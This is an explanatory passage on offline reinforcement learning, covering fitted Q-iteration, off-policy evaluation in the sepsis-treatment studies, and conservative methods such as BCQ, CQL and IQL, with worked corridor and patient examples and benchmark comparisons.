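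Most of the guarantees for fitted Q-iteration assume independent transitions. In Gottesman's cohort, each patient contributed about 13 steps on average, but a patient's steps share that patient's characteristics and lead to a single outcome. Counting steps makes the batch look more than ten times as large as counting patients does. Komorowski's training data had 13,666 patients, of whom 2,635 died, and the learner had to estimate values for 18,750 combinations of state and dose.

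The late reward also makes it hard to tell which decision mattered. Jeter's team wanted intermediate rewards, for example for keeping blood pressure up. They had rebuilt the method with one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients, and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version of the policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one patient proves little. They also cited trials in which treatments improved short-term measurements but worsened survival. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) similarly warned in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that a learner rewarded only for blood pressure might overdose patients on vasopressors. Choosing an intermediate reward requires knowing which short-term goals lead to survival, and doctors do not agree on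 those goals for sepsis.

The guidelines add that a policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later, if standards of treatment shift. The Boston records run from 2001 to 2012. If antibiotics reach patients sooner in the later years, the same dose of fluid in the same recorded state has different effects than before, and the regression fits an average of the two periods that matches neither.

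### Checking a policy without trying it

A patient's outcome depends on the treatment, and the record shows only the outcome of the treatment the patient got.

*Importance sampling* deals with this by reweighting whole patient histories. If π is the new policy and π_b the doctors' policy, the estimate from n patients is

V̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ · Gᵢ

wᵢ = product over all decisions t of π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

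where Gᵢ is the return of patient i. The probability of a history multiplies the probabilities of the decisions by those of the patient's responses. The responses follow the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and nobody has to model them. On average the estimate is exactly right, provided that the doctors sometimes take every action π might take and that the record contains whatever they based their choices on.

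The problem is the spread around that average. If one ratio can be as large as C, the weight after H decisions can be as large as Cᴴ, and Jiang and Xie's error bound grows in proportion to √(Cᴴ/n). If doctors chose the advised dose 60% of the time at every step, about 500 of 3,855 patients would match the policy through four decisions and about 5 through thirteen.

Even the matching patients do not count equally. Suppose doctors withhold a drug from stable patients 80% of the time and from critical patients 20% of the time, and the question is what would happen if they always withheld it. Ten patients go through two decisions each:

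| Number of patients | Condition at the two decisions | Drug | Weight of each | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | stable, stable | never | 1/(0.8 × 0.8) = 1.56 | survived |
| 1 | stable, critical | never | 1/(0.8 × 0.2) = 6.25 | died |
| 6 | any | at least once | 0 | no effect on the estimate |

Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the estimate is 3 × 1.56/10, or 47% survival. Had the one critical patient lived, it would have been 109%. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which gives 43% and 100% in the two cases. The result still hangs on one person. A standard measure of this is the *effective sample size*,

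(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which is 10.9²/46.4, or about 2.6 patients out of ten.

If the batch did not include the critical patient, the weighted estimate for never giving the drug would be 100% survival. Real batches usually lack such patients, because doctors seldom leave critical patients untreated. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns that withholding treatment from critical patients can score misleadingly well for this reason, and does not use statistical evaluation.

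The effect appeared in the 2018 sepsis study. Jeter and colleagues noticed that a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the study's 500 models. Komorowski's team answered that the estimate for that policy uses only the healthiest patients, and that their own policy could not be benefiting in the same way because it gives more vasopressors than doctors do. They were right about the first point. The second rules out one way the estimate could be inflated, but any policy's score comes mainly from patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy would, and those patients can be unusual for other reasons.

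Gottesman's team measured how unusual the patients who counted in the evaluation of one of the team's own policies were. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, and those patients stayed in intensive care for 3.7 four-hour blocks instead of the usual 13. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the full course of treatment for only 167 patients.

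Komorowski's team avoided zero weights by letting the policy take each of the 24 other actions with a small probability, 1% in total. A disagreement then makes a history's weight about 2,400 times smaller than an agreement on an equally common action would. Such a weight is close to zero for most purposes, so the adjustment does little to enlarge the effective sample.

The formula also needs π_b, but medical records do not include the probabilities of doctors' decisions, so an analyst has to estimate them from those same records. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that badly calibrated estimates could make the evaluation highly inaccurate even in a simple navigation problem.

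### Lower mortality where the doses agree

A simpler check uses no weights. Komorowski's team compared the doses patients received with the doses the policy advised, and found that mortality was lowest where the two agreed. A plot of mortality against the difference in dose is U-shaped.

Gottesman's team drew the same plot for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone, and got U-shapes for both. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three curves apart. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the distance from zero whatever the policy is. Most doses are also small and a few are very large, so all but the highest dose level are close to zero on the scale of the plot, and most policies look like the no-treatment policy. A U-shape is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good.

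### Estimating with the same assumptions

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the product of weights because it works one step at a time, but it requires the same assumptions as fitted Q-iteration, including that the state omits nothing relevant. In the example with the two kinds of patient, it would estimate survival at 54% with the drug and 76% without, however large the batch, and so confirm the learner's mistake. Importance sampling would also fail there, since the doctors' true treatment probabilities depend on something missing from the record.

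Such estimates can also be impossible. Gottesman's team built a model of the patients from their training records and used it to estimate the learned policy's value. With their rewards and a discount factor of 0.95, the doctors' policy is worth about 30, and a policy that prevented every death would be worth about 50 if patients stayed as long as before. The model's estimate was about 70, which would require preventing every death and cutting stays by more than half.

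### Policies near practice, and bounds in place of estimates

Gottesman's team advised limiting a learner to treatments that doctors use and to policies that resemble current practice, so that it picks out the best of the decisions doctors already make. They also suggested policies that offer several treatments with different probabilities, which leaves the choice to the doctor and gives more patients a weight above zero. Staying close to current practice keeps the weights small. For example, if no ratio exceeds 1.05, no weight after 13 decisions exceeds 1.9, whereas with the 60% agreement above, weights can reach 766. But a policy this close to current practice can improve on it only a little.

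Bruns-Smith and Zhou modified fitted Q-iteration to account for hidden confounding. The analyst first chooses a number Λ, which limits how much an unrecorded factor could raise or lower the odds of a treatment. In each round, the regression then estimates the worst average target consistent with this limit instead of the plain average.

In the example with two kinds of patient, doctors treat half of all patients, so the odds are 1 to 1. Severity raises them to 9 to 1 or lowers them to 1 to 9, so Λ is 9. With that limit, the record is consistent with anything from 30% to 74% survival if everyone gets the drug, and from 42% to 87% if nobody does. The ranges contain the true survival rates, 70% and 60%, but overlap too much to show which choice is better. A learner that maximises the worst case would still withhold the drug, because the worst case is 42% survival without it and 30% with it.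 That is the wrong choice, but the learner's estimate of survival would be 42% instead of 76%.

The method requires that the recorded state be enough to predict the next one, without earlier history. Analysts can test this requirement, which rules out hidden factors that persist independently of the recorded state, such as a patient's income. If the test fails, Bruns-Smith and Zhou recommend collecting better measurements or using methods for partly observed systems. They demonstrated the method on the Boston sepsis records, where nobody knows the right answer.

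Other work reports the worst case for an existing policy. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) did this in a sepsis simulator, again using a number Λ to set how far the real system may differ from the data. With no difference allowed, the policy's estimated value was 0.532. It fell to 0.515 at Λ = 2 and to 0.338 at Λ = 4, and the spread between repeated runs grew about tenfold. The Λ that fits a real hospital can't be read from the table and has to come from medical knowledge.

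Researchers can also study the doctors who would receive the advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical-care physicians chose treatments for sepsis cases with AI advice, and the researchers compared their choices with experts' ratings of the possible treatments. Such studies can measure how advice changes decisions, including when doctors choose a treatment close to the advised one. Measuring whether more patients survive requires a prospective trial, and Komorowski's team wrote in 2019 that their system would need one before any clinical use.

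## What replaced the assumption that the data cover everything?

The classical guarantees for fitted Q-iteration required a batch that covers whatever any policy could reach, and few real logs do. Around 2018, researchers began changing the algorithm so that it needs only a batch that covers one good policy. The modified algorithm has to avoid policies that the batch doesn't cover, which plain fitted Q-iteration does not do.

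In the three-cell corridor, the data had no record of moving left from cell 2, the regression valued that move at 200, and the walker went back and forth forever. If the maximum in each target runs only over actions recorded in the next cell, the only choice in cell 2 is to move right, which is worth 75. Moving right from cell 1 is then worth 0.75 × 75 = 56.25, which is correct, and the other three values are also correct. If the final policy obeys the same restriction, it goes right in every cell and is optimal. The regression still values moving left from cell 2 at 200, but nothing uses that value, and the missing record does no harm because the best policy never makes that move.

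Jiang and Xie call the two requirements *all-policy* and *single-policy* coverage. The coefficient C_π measures the second. It uses each state-action pair's share of the visits made by a policy π, where a visit t steps from the start has weight γᵗ and the weights are scaled to sum to one. C_π is the largest ratio of a pair's share under π to its share of the batch. Starting from cell 1, the best policy's three moves have shares of 25%, 19% and 14%, and the rest falls after the episode has ended. Each of the five recorded moves makes up 20% of the batch, so C_π is 1.25, while the coefficient for all policies is infinite.

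### Restricting the choice of actions

The restricted maximum comes from Fujimoto and colleagues, who proposed it in the same paper that described extrapolation error. The target for a recorded transition becomes

r + γ · max over a′ recorded in s′ of Q(s′, a′)

They proved that in a deterministic problem, Q-learning with this target finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. From any recorded state, that policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data. The batch must be *coherent*, meaning that every next state is also the start of some record unless the episode ended there. Otherwise, some next states would have no recorded actions to maximize over. Logs of complete episodes are always coherent.

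With continuous measurements, the same state almost never occurs twice, so looking up its recorded actions is useless. *Batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ) trains a generative network to produce actions similar to those in the log for a given state. It draws several candidate actions, uses another network to shift each one by at most Φ, and takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. BCQ reduces to imitation with one candidate and no shift, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of candidates grows and the limit on shifts is removed.

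BCQ also trains two Q-networks and weights the lower estimate more heavily. If the two estimates for an action are 10 and 14 and the lower one gets a weight of 0.75, the target uses 11. This lowers values where the estimates differ, which tends to happen where data are scarce.

BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data on all the kinds of batch where DDPG had failed, using the same settings throughout. It also clearly beat an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily otherwise, after training on 100,000 of that expert's transitions. When the expert acted without noise or random actions, plain imitation performed best.

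Staying close to the behaviour policy works poorly when that policy is bad. If the logged actions are uniformly random, a learner that must match their proportions has to act almost at random too. Kumar and colleagues therefore designed BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) to let the learned policy choose actions in any proportions, provided the behaviour policy might have taken them. BEAR compares a few sampled actions from each policy using a distance called *maximum mean discrepancy*, which, with few samples, depends mainly on which actions occur and only weakly on how often. It also trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest estimate to improve the policy.

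A more common method is to add a penalty of log(π(a | s)/π_D(a | s)), where π_D is the behaviour policy. Jiang and Xie consider this penalty weak. If the learned policy takes an action a million times as often as π_D does, the penalty is only 13.8. It also controls each decision separately, so small departures from π_D can multiply over a long episode, much as importance sampling weights do.

### Filtering out rare states

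BCQ and BEAR are among the methods that do not account for how rare a state is. Suppose a state occurs in three of 10,000 records, and two of the three contain the same action. The estimated probability of that action in that state is 67%, which would pass any reasonable threshold, even though the data contain only two examples of it there.

Liu and colleagues test the state and action together. They estimate the density μ̂(s, a) of the batch and choose a threshold b. In fitted Q-iteration, the target changes to

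r + γ · max over a′ of ζ(s′, a′) · Q(s′, a′)

where ζ is 1 if μ̂(s′, a′) is at least b and 0 otherwise. With b = 0.001, the action above fails the test, since its share of the batch is 0.0002. The final policy uses the same filter. Filtered pairs get a value of zero, which is a cautious estimate only because the analysis assumes that no return is negative. If a plant recorded costs as negative rewards, zero would be the most attractive value of all.

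Their guarantee compares the learned policy with any policy that rarely leaves the state-action pairs the filter keeps. The concentrability coefficient becomes U/b, where U is the highest density any policy can reach and b is the chosen filter threshold. A higher b tightens the bound but shrinks the set of policies it covers. The version based on fitted Q-iteration has an extra error term, which roughly measures how far the comparison policy is from making the best choice at well-recorded pairs. The version based on policy iteration does not have this term.

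Liu and colleagues tested the filter on balancing a pole, using 10,000 transitions from behaviour policies that chose actions at random 10% to 90% of the time. The filter did better than both imitation and plain fitted Q-iteration at every level of randomness, which BCQ's rule did not. However, Liu and colleagues reported each method's result with its best threshold, which they found by testing the policies. On Hopper, BCQ learned a good policy and then lost it as training continued. Filtering out the rarest 2% of states prevented this.

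### Lowering the values of unsupported actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which Aviral Kumar, Aurick Zhou, George Tucker and Sergey Levine published in 2020, leaves the set of actions alone and changes the regression loss. For discrete actions, the usual version minimises

½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ] + α · E[ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where both averages run over the batch, y is the usual target and the sum runs over all actions a′. The logarithm of the sum is close to the largest Q-value in the state. The second term therefore pushes down whichever action has the highest value and pushes up the recorded one.

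In cell 2 of the corridor, the move missing from the data has no target to keep its value up. While that value is 200, it receives nearly all of the downward push. Once it has dropped well below 75, the push almost vanishes, and the recorded move settles at its correct value. A neural network would respond less neatly, because lowering one value also changes others.

The penalty also changes the values of recorded actions. Suppose two actions in the same state both have a target of 10, but one makes up 90% of the records for that state and the other 10%. With α = 1, their fitted values are 10.13 and 8.84. The learner therefore prefers the common action, although the two are equally good according to the data.

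The second term is also the loss for imitation. If a policy takes actions with probabilities proportional to exp Q(s, a), then log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) is the negative log-probability of the recorded action. With a very large α, CQL therefore imitates the recorded actions, and with α = 0 it is fitted Q-iteration with the chosen target. BCQ can also be set anywhere between imitation and fitted Q-iteration.

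### Avoiding unrecorded actions altogether

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced in 2021, never evaluates an action outside the batch during training. It fits a second function V(s) to the Q-values of recorded actions with an asymmetric squared error. If u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is τ·u² when u is positive and (1 − τ)·u² when it is negative. V(s) is the average of those Q-values when τ = 0.5 and approaches the highest of them as τ approaches 1.

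In cell 1 of the corridor, the two recorded moves are worth 50 and 56.25. If they are equally common, V is 53.1 with τ = 0.5 and 55.6 with τ = 0.9. If the better move makes up only 1% of the records, V is 50.5 with τ = 0.9, so a good but rare action barely raises V unless τ is very close to 1.

The learner then fits Q to the target r + γ · V(s′) with an ordinary squared error. The two fits have to be separate because applying the lopsided error directly to the targets would favour lucky outcomes as well as good actions. On the slippery floor, the learner would treat a successful step as the normal result. Finally, it trains the policy by weighted imitation, in which each recorded action counts more the further its Q-value lies above V.

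### Why caution gives a guarantee

The theory behind these methods starts from confidence intervals. Suppose that in the earlier example, which had a usual treatment and ten rarer ones with five records each, 600 of 1,000 patients survived under the usual treatment and all five survived under one of the rare ones. A learner that compares averages would pick the rare treatment. A standard inequality gives lower limits on survival rates that, with 95% probability, hold for all eleven treatments at once. The limit is 55% for the usual treatment and 27% for the rare one, so a learner that compares lower limits picks the usual treatment.

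Let a\* be the best action and â the action whose value has the highest lower limit. The true value of â is at least its lower limit, which is at least the lower limit of a\*. The loss from choosing â is therefore at most the distance between the true value of a\* and its lower limit. This bound doesn't depend on how badly the data measure the other actions. Jiang and Xie add that the argument also works if a\* is replaced by any action with a decent value and a narrow interval.

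Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang carried this over to fitted Q-iteration in 2021. As Jiang and Xie present their method, each round fits the usual targets and then subtracts from the fit a width b(s, a), chosen so that the exact Bellman update is very likely within b of the fit at every pair. The next round uses the lowered values. The learned policy then falls short of any comparison policy by at most

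2 · Σ γᵗ · (average width at the pairs the comparison policy visits at step t)

For linear features, the width has a formula that reduces to β/√(N + 1) for a table, where N is the number of records of the state-action pair and β is a constant. A pair with 99 records has a tenth of the width of a pair with none.

This method requires a stronger condition on the function class than Bellman completeness. The lowered function is generally outside the class, so the class must contain the Bellman update of every function, including those outside it. A linear class does this only if the environment is a linear Markov decision process.

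Tengyang Xie and colleagues proposed a less demanding principle in 2021, *Bellman-consistent pessimism*. For each policy, the learner keeps all the Q-functions in its class that nearly agree with their own Bellman updates on the batch, and scores the policy by the lowest starting value among them. It then picks the policy with the highest score. In the corridor with the missing record, where no return can exceed 400, the scores from cell 1 are:

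| Policy | Starting values that fit the batch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Left at once | 50 | 50 |
| Right, then left from cell 2 | 0 to 300 | 0 |
| Right twice, then left from cell 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right three times | 56.25 | 56.25 |

The second policy uses the missing move, whose value can be anything from 0 to 400, so it gets the lowest possible score. The learner goes right three times.

The loss compared with any policy π is at most of the order of

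V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C_π · ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

where |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate Q-functions and policies, and C_π refers to the comparison policy alone. The class must contain the Q-function of every candidate policy, but completeness has to hold only for the comparison policy.

Searching all policies this way is impractical. Xie and colleagues also gave a version that starts from a random policy and gradually shifts it towards actions with high pessimistic values. This version is efficient for linear function classes, but it needs completeness for every policy it might produce and has to store every earlier Q-function.

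Learning is also possible with only single-policy coverage and realizability. Jiang and Xie describe a 2022 method that learns the optimal values together with the ratio of how often the best policy visits each state-action pair to how often the pair appears in the batch. The designer needs one function class that contains the optimal values and another that contains the ratio. Halving the permitted loss takes about 64 times as much data, compared with four times for the bound above.

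None of these proofs applies to the deep networks that people train in practice. Reliable widths are hard to compute for a neural network, so people often treat its last layer as if it were a set of fixed linear features. Implementations of Bellman-consistent pessimism usually go back to targets like those of fitted Q-iteration, because the exact search is hard to tune. Jiang and Xie say that both shortcuts break the guarantees. Continuous actions are normally handled with a separate policy network, and Jiang and Xie call doing this efficiently an open problem.

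### How the methods compare today

The largest comparison so far is by Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained ten methods on 114 datasets, with about 200 different settings for most combinations of method and dataset, and used nearly a million hours of GPU time. A score of 0 equals random behaviour and 1 equals the average return in the dataset. The table gives the mean over the middle half of each group of datasets:

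| Tasks | Imitation | Imitation of the best episodes | BCQ | IQL | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 0.222 | 0.246 | 0.499 | 0.570 | 0.878 |
| Robot hand | 0.573 | 0.691 | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.605 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 1.735 | 1.692 | 0.161 | 1.533 | 2.129 |
| Ball in a maze | 0.188 | 0.223 | 0.283 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| Walking robots and similar | 1.020 | 1.028 | 1.017 | highest of all ten | 1.035 |

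ACT, the best method overall on these continuous tasks, is a kind of imitation that predicts short sequences of actions and learns no values. BCQ and IQL did more than twice as well as simple imitation on the four-legged robot. BCQ was also the best method for the ball in a maze, but it hardly learned anything in the kitchen environment. On the walking robots almost everything scored close to 1, largely because many of those datasets came from well-trained controllers and left little room for improvement. The uncertainty in the scores is large, about ±0.5 for the robot hand.

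On 52 Atari games with 100,000 recorded states each, imitation of the best episodes came first, ordinary imitation second and CQL third, with BCQ far behind. CQL came last on the continuous tasks. This surprised Omi and colleagues, so they ran the original CQL code on their own datasets and got about the same results.

CQL does much better in other comparisons. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares methods on nine older datasets of walking robots and a group of maze tasks, on a scale where 100 is an expert. Averaged over five of the nine walking-robot datasets, CQL scores 66, IQL 65, TD3+BC 60 and the paper's own method 82. TD3+BC is TD3 with a term that pulls the policy towards the recorded action. The two studies use different datasets, and the choice of datasets can change which method wins. When Omi and colleagues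 drew random sets of 10 to 15 of their continuous datasets, a common size for published comparisons, the winner differed from the overall winner in 20–25% of cases.

It is hard to name a best method, but most of the value-based ones use the repeated regression of fitted Q-iteration, done in small steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026), for example, runs TD3+BC, CQL and BCQ through one program. All three fit Q to the target r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the learned policy's next action and the Q-values in the target come from an older copy of the network. The methods differ in how they choose a′ and in what they add to the loss.

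Plain fitted Q-iteration is still a reasonable choice when the data are varied enough. Unrestricted learners worked well on the Atari logs and on Yarats and colleagues' exploratory data. When a learner has good data everywhere, restricting it mostly keeps it from using some of those data.

### What caution cannot fix

A cautious learner can be only about as good as the best policy the batch covers. Suppose the corridor's log lacks the move *right* from cell 2 instead of the move *left*. With the restricted maximum, a walker in cell 1 exits on the left and earns 50, and one in cell 2 goes left and earns 37.5. The best policy would earn 56.25 and 75 from those cells. No setting of the penalty recovers the difference, because the log contains no move from cell 2 to cell 3.

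The other problem is choosing the settings. In Omi and colleagues' continuous tasks, the setting that mattered most for CQL was the threshold controlling its penalty. For ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, it was the weight on staying near recorded actions. Six of the methods averaged 0.47 on 25 tasks with a software library's default settings, 0.70 with settings chosen from results on *other* tasks, and 0.93 when tuned on the task itself. Tuning meant running each policy for 100 episodes in the simulator. Someone with only a hospital's records can't do that, so they should probably expect something closer to 0.70, and even that assumes their problem resembles those in the benchmark.

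Fitted Q-evaluation is the obvious substitute for trials, and Omi and colleagues cite an earlier study of 2,560 policies in which it could often rank them correctly. But it has its own settings to choose. Jiang and Xie point out that even with just two candidate Q-functions, one of them exactly right, the standard methods can't tell which is right without an extra function class. Liu and colleagues suggest a cruder check for their filter, which is to count how often the learned policy's actions pass the density test in the recorded states and lower the threshold b if too few do.

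A cautious learner can maximise its worst possible return or minimise its worst possible regret, which is the most it could lose by not making the best choice. Suppose the data imply that survival is between 50% and 60% under one treatment and between 30% and 90% under another. The first has the better worst case, but choosing it could mean missing out on 40 percentage points, compared with at most 30 for the second. Jiang and Xie note that the two rules generally lead to different choices.

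A third option is to maximise the worst-case improvement over a reference policy, such as the one already in use. Jiang and Xie describe a 2023 method that learns a set of plausible models of the environment and takes the worst case over that set. If the true environment is in the set, the learned policy is never worse than the reference. When the reference is the policy that collected the data, the batch covers it automatically. For a factory with a working controller, this guarantee may be more useful than one of being close to the best policy in the log.
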